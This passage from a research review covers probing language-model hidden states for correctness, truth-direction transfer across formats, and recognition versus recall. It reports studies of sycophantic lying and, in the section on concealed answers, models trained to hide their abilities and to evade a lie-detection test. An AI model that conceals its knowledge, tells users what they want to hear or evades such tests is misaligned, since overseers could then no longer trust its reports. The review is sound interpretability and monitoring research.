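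After four tokens, the pooled AUROC was 0.849, very close to David's result. Bulut then scored the same probe within each of the 22 problems that had a suitable mix of right and wrong answers. The average AUROC was 0.496 (95% confidence interval 0.466 to 0.527), and it stayed near 0.5 at all ten points tested, up to 512 tokens. The pooled AUROC fell to 0.586 after 16 tokens and to about 0.55 soon after. This drop would be expected if the probe was picking up traces of the question that fade as the model writes.

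This is strong but limited evidence against one interpretation of one kind of probe. The two scores come from different sets of answers, since the pooled score used eight answers from each problem and the within-problem score used all 256 answers to the 22 selected problems. Bulut recovered the hidden states with a compressed copy of the model, whose most likely next token matched the recorded one about 91% of the time. The experiment also covers only maths, one small model and the start of its reasoning.

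Training a probe across problems also does little to make it separate attempts at the same problem, since difficulty alone lowers the training error so much. Bulut checked this afterwards by training a new probe with each problem's average hidden state subtracted. It was still at chance after four tokens and reached 0.556 after 32. Probes trained separately for each problem did well on three of the 22, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92 after four tokens. In two of these, the right answers were four to six times as long as the wrong ones, apparently because the model sometimes answered without reasoning. The hidden states therefore held some information about individual attempts, but only on a few problems, and it contributed little to the pooled score.

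#### Signals that remain when the question is fixed

Other experiments do find a signal when comparing attempts at the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* compared right and wrong attempts at the same logic problem, using only the first 48 tokens of attempts that had not stated an answer by that point. The probe scored the right attempt higher in 74% of 73 pairs, so it was not merely detecting difficulty. But a simple classifier based on the words in those 48 tokens did so in 75%. Both seemed to detect signs that the model was rushing towards a wrong answer. On school maths problems, the probe scored the right attempt higher in 53% of pairs, too close to chance to show an effect.

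Where the probe reads probably matters a great deal. Orgad and colleagues' probe read the exact answer token and did better than chance at choosing between answers to the same question, which difficulty can't explain. Bulut's probe read the opening words of the reasoning, long before most answers existed, so the two findings are compatible. However, the visible answer text could still explain Orgad and colleagues' result, because different answers to a question contain different words.

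### Is a sense of difficulty worth having?

Predicting difficulty could still count as self-knowledge, because difficulty varies between models. A question about an obscure footballer may be hard for one model and easy for another that was trained on more text about football. If a model's hidden states predict which questions are hard for that particular model, they contain information that the question's text does not.

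Kadavath and colleagues' comparison of two models offers some evidence for this, as does the success of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' trivia direction on unfamiliar subjects. But the reply is only partly right, because such a signal can be useful knowledge about the model without being knowledge about a particular answer.

In the two-task example, a system that attempts only the task with the higher score raises its accuracy from 50% to 90%. A system can also use this kind of score to send hard questions to a stronger model, search the web before answering, or decide which questions get more computing time. But the score can't be used to pick the one good attempt out of ten at the hard task, because all ten have the same score and a random choice succeeds 10% of the time. For the same reason, a monitor can't use it to detect when a particular attempt has gone wrong or which sentence of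 a long answer is false. The distinction between a task's difficulty and an attempt's correctness also matters for agent monitors, because the runs they check often cover tasks of very different difficulty.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tested both kinds of use on logic problems, with probes that read much more of each answer. When the system declined the 30% of answers it scored lowest, accuracy on the rest was 92.6% with hidden states and 88.4% with simple features such as length and token probability. When it had to choose one of four answers, the probe picked a right one for 34 of 39 questions, compared with 35 for simple features that needed no hidden states and 23 expected by chance. Many of the groups of four included an unfinished answer that was easy to avoid.

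### Controls for a convincing study

A study that claims to have found a correctness signal in free answers needs to rule out the following explanations.

| What else could explain the score | Control |
|---|---|
| The labels reward length or wording | Grade answers by meaning, have people check a sample, and test how well length alone predicts the labels |
| The visible text gives the result away | Train classifiers on the same text the model had processed when the probe read it, including a fine-tuned language model as well as simple features |
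| The output already contains the signal | Combine token probabilities, agreement between samples and stated confidence, then measure the gain from adding hidden states |
| Some questions are easier | Compare with a question-only baseline, and report within-question AUROC over several attempts |
| The questions are hard for every model | Check whether the probe predicts this model's success better than another model's |
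| Training and test data overlap | Keep all attempts at a question on the same side of the split, and test on answers that did not appear in training |

The controls needed depend on what a tool is meant to do. One that sends hard questions to a stronger model can rely on difficulty, so it only has to beat a good question-only baseline, but one meant to catch individual mistakes needs a within-question test.

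That test can take a lot of compute, because it requires questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. Only 22 of Bulut's 128 problems qualified, even with 256 answers to each. Answers to the same question are also not independent, so confidence intervals should come from resampling whole questions. Otherwise, a thousand answers to 20 questions will look like much stronger evidence than they are.

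To compare multiple-choice with free generation, researchers should use the same questions and controls in both formats and label each answer separately. They should also report the baseline next to the gain, because a gain of 0.004 over a baseline of 0.971 and a gain of 0.039 over a baseline of 0.769 are similar shares of the remaining room for improvement.

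## Does a probe trained in one format work in another?

A probe often keeps working without retraining if the new text is still a short factual claim and the probe is applied right after it. It can fail when more text follows the claim, when the prompt includes a request for a verdict, or when a user presses the model to agree with a wrong answer. Most of this evidence comes from answers that researchers supplied, so it is less informative about answers that models write themselves.

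### From plain statements to questions

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* tested whether probes trained on plain statements also work on multiple-choice questions and on trivia answers that Llama 3.1 8B had written. The probes read the last token at layer 12 of that model.

The multiple-choice test used 50 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU. Each question appeared twice with its options, once followed by the correct letter and once by a wrong one, and the probe had to tell the two apart. All four kinds of probe transferred to this task. Adding five worked examples to the prompt generally improved their AUROC, and it made almost no difference if three of the five gave wrong answers. The probes seem to have responded to the final answer, not to how truthful the prompt was overall.

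Probes trained on MMLU generally had a lower AUROC than probes trained on statements, even though training on the right format should be an advantage. One likely reason is that the MMLU training set had only about 4,000 examples, fewer than the 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. Many of the questions were probably also too hard for the model, so the labels didn't match what it had learned. A small or noisy training set can therefore make the relearning test look worse than the transfer test.

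For trivia, the model wrote 20 answers to each question. The researchers kept the answers that their best probe scored above 0.5, which was 80.3% of them. Accuracy was 55.3% over all the answers and 64.1% over those they kept. From these figures, the probe accepted about 93% of the right answers but rejected only about 35% of the wrong ones. If we use nothing but its accept-or-reject verdict as a score, the AUROC is

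(0.93 + 0.35) / 2 = 0.64

The probe's full scores may well rank the answers better than this, but as a filter it let most mistakes through.

The trivia test also pools answers to many questions, so question difficulty could explain part of its result. Difficulty can't explain the MMLU result, because that test includes one right and one wrong answer to every question. The MMLU result is therefore better evidence that the probe detects correctness, but only the trivia result covers answers the model worded itself.

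Calibration transferred less reliably than ranking. The researchers measured calibration with the same ten-bin method as Kadavath and colleagues, and with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Always predicting 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25. More worked examples usually improved the AUROC, but they improved calibration only for one kind of probe on trivia.

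### Several kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues tested how well probes transfer between five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. In the fiction set, for example, it is true that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor. They used Llama 3.3 70B and averaged the hidden states over the tokens of each answer. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of truth and transferred well to the others. A probe trained on definitions reached 0.99 on facts about the world.

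The ethics set also had a different format. The model's reply was either "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong", after a description of what someone did, while in the other four sets it was a full claim. Good transfer to and from the ethics set is therefore modest evidence that a probe trained on one format can work on the other. The researchers supplied the answers in all five sets.

The same probes did barely better than chance on sycophantic lying, where a model tells users what they want to hear. Ying and colleagues first asked the model science and maths questions from MMLU. They then asked again, adding a biography of an expert user who favoured a particular option. If the model switched to the user's option, they labelled its answer a lie. For comparison, they kept the biography and question but had the user favour the model's original answer. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth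 distinguished the lies from the comparison answers with an AUROC of only about 0.55.

These labels depend on whether the model contradicts its earlier answer, not on whether its new answer is correct. But the probes still failed when the researchers kept only questions the model had originally answered correctly, so that every lie was also a wrong answer.

This test changed two things at once, putting the model under pressure and having it answer with a letter. A comparison with the model before its chat training helps separate their effects. On the same lettered answers, probes trained on four of the kinds of truth scored 0.74 in the earlier version of the 70B model and 0.62 in the chat version (with slightly different probe settings from the main test). The letter format can't explain that difference, but it could still explain part of the gap between 0.74 and the near-perfect scores on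 plain claims.

The other failure came from prompts that told the model to pretend to be dishonest. Under these prompts, a true statement goes against the user's instructions, so Ying and colleagues labelled true statements as lies and false ones as honest. A probe trained on this data had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of truth.

Reversing every score would turn this into 0.72, so the probe had learned something about literal truth, but with the labels reversed. Transfer fails more seriously in the opposite direction. Probes trained on ordinary truth scored about 0.55 on the dishonesty prompts, so they tracked neither literal truth, which would give a score close to 0, nor compliance with the prompt, which would give a score close to 1.

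### Text before and after the claim

Even a short instruction can change the direction a probe needs. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on bare statements at every layer of the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B, then applied them to the same kind of statement placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:".

For simple facts about cities, the old and new directions were almost at right angles. The loss in AUROC depended on the task and the layer. Probes for sums got worse but did not collapse. Probes for simple and negated facts about cities dropped sharply at some layers, and probes for statements that involve counting cities had large losses at every layer.

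Poulis and colleagues tested which part of the prompt changed the direction. Replacing the final colon with a full stop made little difference, but when they dropped the word "Answer" and kept the question, the direction stayed close to the one for bare statements. The change seems to occur mainly when the model is about to give a verdict, because its hidden state then has to help produce a reply as well as represent the sentence just read. Even the nonsense line "Green table running bright." followed by a statement and "Answer:" altered the direction, though less than a request to judge the statement did.

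Probes trained on sums with two operations transferred poorly to facts about cities when the statements stood alone, but the average AUROC was 0.96 when both tasks came with an instruction to judge the statements. A shared prompt can therefore help a probe transfer between subjects, though a probe can also fail within a single subject if the prompt changes.

How well a probe transfers also depends on the layer. At layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on facts about cities had an AUROC close to 0 on the negations of those facts, which fits the early-layer reversal that Marks and Tegmark had found. By the middle layers, the probe worked well on the negations. At layer 12, a direction that depends on negation was still about as prominent as one that doesn't. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* used layer 12 of the base version of this model, so its probes might have transferred better if they had been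 trained on a later layer.

Text after the claim causes a different problem. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (Ichmoukhamedov and Martens, 2025) turned 5,202 true and false statements into short chats in which an assistant gives the information. In longer versions, the conversation then moved on to small talk. The probes always read the last token, which in the longer chats came after the small talk.

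Probes trained on bare statements transferred well to chats that ended with the claim, but very poorly to longer chats. Training on short chats instead of statements didn't solve this. The researchers had already subtracted the average hidden state for each format and topic, so a badly placed cut-off alone can't explain the failure.

They then ended every conversation with the same request to decide whether it contained lies. This greatly improved transfer from short to long chats but slightly worsened transfer between some of the short formats. A request to count letters also helped, though less, so part of the benefit came from having the same ending everywhere and the rest from directing the model back to the truth of what the assistant had said. Needing such a request is a serious limitation for a monitor that reads only the end of a reply, because most free replies continue past their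 first claim.

### From fixed choices to sentences

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, came closest to testing whether a probe trained on fixed options works on free sentences. They used a probe to check whether training can make a model believe false facts, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

Slocum and colleagues trained the probe on 200 true and false examples. Each prompt described something, such as an airline, and offered two categories, such as company and artist. The answer named one of them. They then applied the probe to two kinds of test about the implanted facts, one with lettered answers to two-option questions and the other with chat replies that stated the fact in a sentence.

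Slocum and colleagues counted how often the probe classed the false version as true and the true version as false. For lettered answers, this rate was high in models trained or prompted to accept the false fact. For chat replies, the rate in those models was more moderate. But the rate for chat replies was also high in the original model, which had been neither trained nor prompted to accept the false fact, so they suspect that the probe works less well on chat.

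This result is a warning sign for any probe trained on fixed choices, but the test was not a strong one. The researchers generated the chat replies in advance, and some of the facts concerned events after the model's training, which it could not have known about. An error rate also doesn't show whether the probe's ranking failed or only its cut-off did.

In the same experiment, when a system prompt asserted a false fact, the truth probe often classed it as true, even though the prompted model tended to give up the claim when challenged. In free generation, a model continues from its own earlier sentences, so one false claim could lead a probe to class later claims that agree with it as true.

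### Training on many datasets

If a probe has learned patterns specific to one format, an obvious remedy is to train it on several. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this with Llama 2 7B Chat in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA was 82.3% accurate on new questions from that benchmark, but averaged 54.4% on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%.

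The researchers then trained the probe on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task, including multiple choice, fact checking and long answers. Accuracy on the same eight test datasets rose to about 70%, although their three kinds of task (short answers, summaries and sentence completion) were absent from the training data. The variety of datasets mattered far more than the number of examples in each, since ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800.

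The probe transferred well to short trivia answers but poorly to one set of news summaries. On the trivia answers, it reached 71.4% without training on any short-answer dataset, close to the 74.5% it reached after also training on the trivia dataset. On the summaries, the corresponding figures were 64.0% and 90.2%.

Asking the model whether the trivia answers were correct gave 69.9%, so even there the probe added little. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the better of two probes averaged 73.9% over all eight datasets, while asking the model averaged 72.7%.

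GPT-4 Turbo wrote the wrong trivia answers and apparently also the wrong answers in some of the training datasets, so the probe could have transferred partly by detecting GPT-4's style. None of the wrong answers came from the model being probed.

Ying and colleagues also trained one probe on all their datasets, including sycophantic lying and the dishonesty prompts. It did about as well on each dataset as the best probe for that dataset. A single direction can therefore separate true from false, or honest from dishonest, in all of these settings, even though training on only one setting may not find it.

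One way to understand this is to write a probe's weights as

w = g + s

where g is a part that works in every format and s is a part that works only in the format used for training. In a new format, s adds noise or even points the wrong way. Training on many formats at once favours g, because no single s helps with all of them.

The combined probe had labelled examples from every setting it was tested on, so this is not the transfer test. It is closer to the relearning test, except that one direction must work in every setting. The result shows that a shared direction exists in these datasets, but not that it will work in a new one. Ying and colleagues found five such directions at right angles to each other, so the shared direction isn't unique.

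The model may not rely on the shared direction either. Pushing Llama 3.1 8B's internal values along directions specific to one kind of truth slightly raised, on average, the model's preference for right answers over wrong ones, while pushing along the shared direction slightly lowered it.

### The transfer results side by side

The results below are AUROCs unless marked otherwise. "Own" is the score of a probe trained on the test format.

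| Study | Trained on | Tested on | Model, layer and token | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Probing the Geometry of Truth* | Statements | MMLU questions with a chosen letter | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 12, last token | Generally above own |
| *Probing the Geometry of Truth* | Statements | The model's own trivia answers | Same | 0.64 from accept-or-reject verdicts |
| Ying and colleagues | Definitions | Facts about the world | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, layer 33, average over the answer | 0.99; own above 0.95 |
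| Ying and colleagues | Five kinds of truth | Lettered answers under user pressure | Same | About 0.55; own above 0.95, a drop of at least 0.40 |
| Ying and colleagues | Statements after a dishonesty prompt | Five kinds of truth | Same | About 0.28; own above 0.95 |
| Poulis and colleagues | Bare statements | Statements with a request to judge them | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, all layers, last token | Sharp drops at some layers for simple facts |
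| Poulis and colleagues | Counting over two cities | Counting over five cities | Same model, layer 25, last token | 0.57; own 0.82, a drop of 0.25 |
| Ichmoukhamedov and Martens | Statements | Chats that end with the claim | Llama 3 8B Instruct and Ministral 8B, layers 12–20, last token | Good accuracy |
| Ichmoukhamedov and Martens | Statements or short chats | Chats that continue after the claim | Same | Very poor accuracy |
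| Slocum and colleagues | Choices between two categories | Sentences in a chat | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, layer 35, last token | Many errors, even in the original model |
| Liu and colleagues | TruthfulQA | Eight other datasets | Llama 2 7B Chat, selected attention heads, last token | 54.4% accuracy, down from 82.3% on TruthfulQA |
| Liu and colleagues | 41 datasets | The same eight datasets | Same | 69.2% accuracy; 79.1% with the eight added to training |

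The rows differ in model, layer, labels and measure, so the sizes of their drops can't be compared directly.

### Why a transfer fails

A probe can score low in a new format for at least four reasons, which call for different remedies. The table shows how to tell the reasons apart by training new probes on that format.

| What changed | Old probe's AUROC | New probe, same token and layer | New probe, other tokens and layers |
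|---|---|---|---|
| The cut-off | High | High | Not needed |
| The direction | Low | High | Not needed |
| The position of the signal | Low | Low | High somewhere |
| No readable signal | Low | Low | Low everywhere |

A shifted cut-off is the easiest problem to fix. If the new format adds the same vector c to every hidden state, all the scores move by w·c before they are squeezed into probabilities, and the AUROC stays the same. A new cut-off can restore much of the lost accuracy, as it did for Azaria and Mitchell's classifier on sentences the model wrote itself.

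The fix still requires examples from the new format. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens point out that their probe can't judge a single conversation in practice, because someone first has to estimate the average hidden state for that kind of conversation.

A changed direction does lower the AUROC, though a moderate change may do little harm. Suppose hidden states vary equally in all directions, and the averages for right and wrong answers are D standard deviations apart. If the old probe is at an angle θ to the new format's best direction, then

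AUROC = Φ(D·cos θ / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With D = 3, the best direction gives 0.98. A probe at 60° to it still gives 0.86, one at 80° gives 0.64 and one at 90° gives 0.50. Beyond 90°, the AUROC falls below 0.5.

Real hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, which makes ordinary angles misleading. Ying and colleagues therefore used an adjusted version of the cosine:

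cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states across the test data. The formula equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test examples.

For example, hidden states might have only two numbers, which vary independently with variances of 100 and 0.01. The probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) then have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, so they seem nearly opposite. Their adjusted cosine is 0.998, because the second number hardly varies and the two probes give almost the same scores.

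In Ying and colleagues' data, the adjusted cosine explained 98% of the variation in AUROC between datasets, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. This is less surprising given that the adjusted cosine is the correlation between two probes' scores, and a probe that scores examples much like a good probe will also rank them well. It can't predict transfer to an unlabeled format, because calculating it requires a probe trained on that format. But the result shows that a near-right angle between probes, such as the one Poulis and colleagues found, is weak evidence that transfer fails unless AUROC also drops.

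Their counting task gives a clearer example of a changed direction. A probe trained on statements about two cities scored 0.57 on statements about five, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82 at the same layer and token, so the signal was present but the first probe didn't detect it. The model may have solved the two-city version by checking whether each city was in the country, without counting.

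When a new probe also fails at the same token, the signal may be somewhere else. This probably explains the failure in the long chats, since a closing question about lies brought much of the signal back to the last token. Probing right after the claim would test this more directly.

It is hard to show that a signal is absent. Poulis and colleagues asked a model to judge sums with three operations, and even a probe trained on that exact task reached an AUROC of only 0.59. The model may not have worked out the sums, or the information may have been spread over several tokens or required a non-linear probe. Researchers should check whether the model can do the task before they attribute a probe's failure to the format.

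### The missing test

None of these studies trains a probe on option letters and tests it on the same model's free answers to the same questions. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* trained its probes on statements and tested them on answers that the model had written. Slocum and colleagues used fixed choices for training and tested the probes on prepared sentences about other subjects.

Existing results suggest that a probe trained on multiple-choice questions would keep some of its ability to rank answers to simple factual questions in free generation, but it would need a new cut-off and might have to read a different token. It could do much worse if it had learned only which option wins, as Wong and colleagues' probe seems to have done.

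To test this, researchers would have one model answer each question in both multiple-choice and free-response form, and grade the two answers separately. They would train a probe on the model's activations at the multiple-choice answer letters, then apply it unchanged to the exact answer tokens in the free responses, using questions held out of training. A second probe trained on free responses would show how much signal they contain, and a third trained on both formats would show whether a single direction works in both.

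The most informative questions would be ones the model gets right in one format and wrong in the other. Researchers could correct for the average difference between the formats, then check whether the letter-trained probe scores the right answer higher. A probe that detects only how hard the question is would do no better than chance on these pairs of answers. Such questions should not be hard to find, given how often the two formats disagreed in Suzgun and colleagues' news test.

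## Do models recognise correct answers that they do not write?

Models often recognise correct answers that they do not write, but usually only when they are shown those answers. A model may rank "Canberra" above "Sydney" as the capital of Australia and still write "Sydney" when it has to answer without options. Psychologists call identifying a correct answer "recognition" and producing one unaided "recall".

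A probe can only score text that already exists. To test whether hidden states favour the right answer to an open question, researchers therefore have to supply candidate answers, which turns the task back into multiple choice. The result shows which candidate the probe ranks highest, but the model might never have written that answer itself.

### Choosing and producing

Judging a proposed answer is easier than writing one, partly because a verdict takes one token, while an answer usually takes several, each chosen from the whole vocabulary.

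Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, traced the difference between recognising and producing answers to training. They taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to judge proposed answers before they could produce them, and kept the ability to judge for longer when training moved on to unrelated facts. When the researchers replaced a fact with a new version, the models wrote the new answer but accepted both the new and old answers as correct, so a model that accepts an answer may also accept a rival one.

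The gap also appears in large commercial models. GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When it judged proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones, an average of 84%. Some of those judgements could be lucky guesses. If the model judges a share k of the scores reliably and guesses on the rest with 50% accuracy, then 0.84 = k + (1 − k)/2, so k is 0.68. On that assumption, the gap shrinks from 34 points to 18.

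A multiple-choice test can miss a large drop in the accuracy of free-form answers. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that training a model on a specialist subject cut its exact-match accuracy on trivia from 65.0% to 44.0%, while its scores on two multiple-choice benchmarks held steady or rose slightly. The trivia and multiple-choice tests use different questions, so the answer format may not explain the whole difference.

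### Ranking a thousand sampled answers

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, defined knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For each question, they form every possible pair of one right and one wrong candidate and compute

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs

K is the within-question AUROC, except that ties count as zero. A stricter measure, K\*, is 1 if every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and 0 otherwise. The two can differ a lot. If a question has one right answer and 100 wrong ones, and five of the wrong ones score at least as high as the right one, K is 0.95 but K\* is 0.

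The scores can be external (from output probabilities) or internal (from hidden states). By this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external score.

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 random answers to each question from each model, plus its default answer. They added the reference answer if it was missing and used another language model to label all the candidates. The internal score came from a linear probe trained on right and wrong answers to the same questions.

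One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. These are Gemma's scores:

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
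| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe ranked the candidates perfectly, but a monitor with a cut-off of 0.5 would have rejected all six.

The probe had a higher average K than any external score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. Its lead over the best external score averaged 40% in relative terms and ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. Question difficulty can't explain this lead, because K only compares answers to the same question.

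For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the model never wrote the right answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate once the researchers added it to the candidates. In 7.2% of the questions, the model also gave the right answer a probability below 0.01.

In some of these cases, the probe may have scored the added answer highly partly because of its form. The right answers in the probe's training data matched database entries exactly, while the wrong ones were sampled with extra randomness, which makes odd text more likely. The added answers were also database entries. Adding a wrong entry from the same database would test this explanation.

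Recognition also improved accuracy only slightly when the model had to supply its own candidates. The default answers were right 21.2% of the time, averaged over the three models. Picking the most probable of the sampled answers gave 22.3%, and picking the one with the highest probe score gave 23.7%. Accuracy rose to 32.0% when the researchers added missing right answers to the candidates, but that requires already knowing the answer.

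### Where answers go wrong

Many errors seem to start at the first token. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer and let them continue. For answers of two or more tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model.

The first token is also a hint about the answer. Someone who doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics might guess Paris after seeing a "P". Sok and colleagues therefore compared the right first token with a wrong one that began the same type of answer, such as "L" for London, and to which the model gave about the same probability. They used only questions where the right first token was not among the model's leading candidates. Four models continued the right token more confidently than the wrong one in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with the 50% expected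 by chance.

So the models recognised the right start, but only modestly. This wasn't enough to find it, because Llama 3.1 8B was usually even more confident when continuing its own wrong start. The experiment measured confidence from output probabilities, so it shows a gap between recognition and production but doesn't show that the knowledge is visible only in hidden states.

### Reading an answer that a model conceals

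A model may also withhold a correct answer because of a prompt or its training. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a forensic method, the Concealed Information Test, for such cases. In the original test, investigators show a suspect a true detail of the crime among plausible false ones and look for a stronger response to the true one.

Dingeto's version reads the hidden state at the last token of each multiple-choice option. On questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything, it computes

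w = average of (right option's hidden state − mean hidden state of the wrong options)

For a new question, the recognition score of option j is rⱼ = hⱼ·w, and the model supposedly recognises the option with the highest score. Dingeto told eight models to answer wrongly and tried to recover the right options. The accuracy, balanced over the options, was 0.70 to 0.87. On questions the models didn't know, it was 0.28 to 0.40, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing.

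An auditor doesn't have the right answers, so Dingeto also needed a way to separate concealed answers from unknown ones. The first solution was a divergence score:

D = highest recognition score − recognition score of the option the model chose

In multiple choice, D should be large if the model recognises one option and picks another, and small if it recognises none. For a Gemma 2 9B model trained to hide its abilities, D distinguished between concealed and unknown answers with an AUROC of 0.718, compared with 0.645 for a detector based only on the model's outputs.

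Free-generation questions have no answer options, so Dingeto built a list of distinct candidate answers from the model's own samples. Some samples came from the condition in which the model conceals its knowledge, and others from a condition designed to elicit it. Dingeto then placed each candidate after the question in a short text.

D no longer separated the two groups well, because a list of the model's own answers always contains one that it seems to recognise. Suppose the recognition scores are 0.9 for a concealed answer and 0.5 for the model's false reply. For a question the model can't answer, its best guess might score 0.5 and its reply 0.1. D is 0.4 in both cases. Dingeto therefore switched to peak recognition, the highest score on the list, which is 0.9 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

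The free-form results come from trivia questions:

| Model | Recognition picks the right candidate | Text-only classifier picks it | AUROC, concealed against unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.71 | 0.54 | Not applicable |
| Trained to conceal | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.776 |

The recognition test used only questions for which the model had produced both a right and a wrong candidate. For the honest model, chance was 0.42 and choosing the most consistent answer gave 0.56. For the model trained to conceal, recognition beat the text-only classifier by only 0.06, so Dingeto bases the free-form claim on the detector's AUROC, which was 0.123 higher than a behavioural baseline's.

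This is encouraging, but peak recognition compares scores across questions, so a familiar topic could raise it even if the model doesn't know the answer. D is less exposed to this problem because it compares candidates for the same question, and anything that raises all their scores equally cancels out. Dingeto also concedes that free questions provide no clean set of unknown items, which makes the AUROC harder to interpret.

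Unlike Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, the method aims to find answers that the model can write under the right conditions. It can't find an answer that never appears among the samples, so an auditor who doesn't know how to bring out the hidden ability may have an incomplete list of answers. Dingeto also showed that training a model to evade the test could lower its recognition to the level for questions it doesn't know the answer to.

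### Separate signals for knowing and choosing

Early evidence suggested that concealment rarely explains why a probe and a model's output disagree. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared probes with prompted answers for GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two small models by current standards, on three datasets with two possible answers per question. The probes were more accurate in all six comparisons, by between 0.7 and 20.6 percentage points.

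Much of the probes' advantage over the outputs came from better calibration on uncertain questions. Cases where the probe was confidently right and the output confidently wrong were common in only one dataset. Probes and outputs also did well on partly different questions, and averaging their probabilities beat both in four of the six comparisons. Averaging should not have helped if the probe had simply recovered knowledge that the model had but did not express in its output.

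Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, looked for separate signals in newer models. They trained two probes on the hidden states at the end of the prompt, one to predict the right option and another to predict the option the model would choose. Each probe has one direction per option, and its directions span a small subspace of the hidden states. The two subspaces were 60° to 80° apart in the middle layers and nearly at right angles in the last layers. Those angles may exaggerate the separation, since the hidden states still looked moderately similar when projected onto the two subspaces.

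The gap between knowledge and choice depended heavily on the benchmark. These are accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Benchmark | Model's choice | Knowledge probe |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 56.7% | 76.3% |
| BBQ-Age (stereotypes about age) | 59.9% | 89.1% |
| MMLU science and maths | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 85.0% | 85.2% |

The gap was close to zero on the two science benchmarks but large on TruthfulQA, where true and false options differ in wording, and on BBQ, where "undetermined" is the right answer to about half the questions. A trained probe can learn both patterns from its labels, so some of what Park and colleagues call knowledge may be patterns the probe learned from the benchmark.

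They then tried to make the model use the knowledge signal. Leaving out constants, their method finds the smallest change to the hidden state h that satisfies

W_predᵀh′ = W_knowᵀh

where h′ is the changed state and the columns of the two matrices are the probes' directions. In other words, it replaces the scores for the option the model would choose with the scores for the option that seems right. This raised Llama's multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7% to as much as 73.5%.

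The researchers also applied directions learned from multiple choice while Qwen2.5-7B wrote free answers. Accuracy rose from 41.7% to 44.2% on TruthfulQA, barely changed on BBQ-Age (89.7% to 89.9%) and fell slightly on school maths problems (91.6% to 90.7%). Some of the effect may carry over to free generation, but not much. On the maths problems, the model's free answers were far more accurate than the knowledge probe had been in multiple choice (50.3%), presumably because the model could work through each problem in writing. So a probe on a fixed-format prompt can miss knowledge that appears only as the model writes.

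### How much is really hidden?

Much of this "hidden" knowledge may already be in the output probabilities, as it was in Villuri and colleagues' yes/no logic task. Gekhman and colleagues' results partly support this. P(True) was the best external score in every setting and explains why Llama's gap was only 14%. Llama's outputs contained much of the missing knowledge, but only when it was prompted to judge a candidate answer.

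The comparison also favours the probe because Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 labelled questions, whereas P(True) used a prompt with no training. Training the model to answer can remove this advantage. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on question-answer pairs, its direct answers beat a probe on the original model by 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points on two datasets and lost by 1.7 on the third. Hidden knowledge is also supposed to exceed what *any* external score can find, but Gekhman and colleagues tested only three. Their 40% figure therefore better describes the gap between the probe and common output-based methods than the amount of knowledge that only hidden states can reveal.

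Better prompts can bring out much of the knowledge that models fail to state. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, without reading any hidden states. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it after seeing the passage that leads up to it. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% when asked directly. Letting the models reason first reduced these failures to 11–12%.

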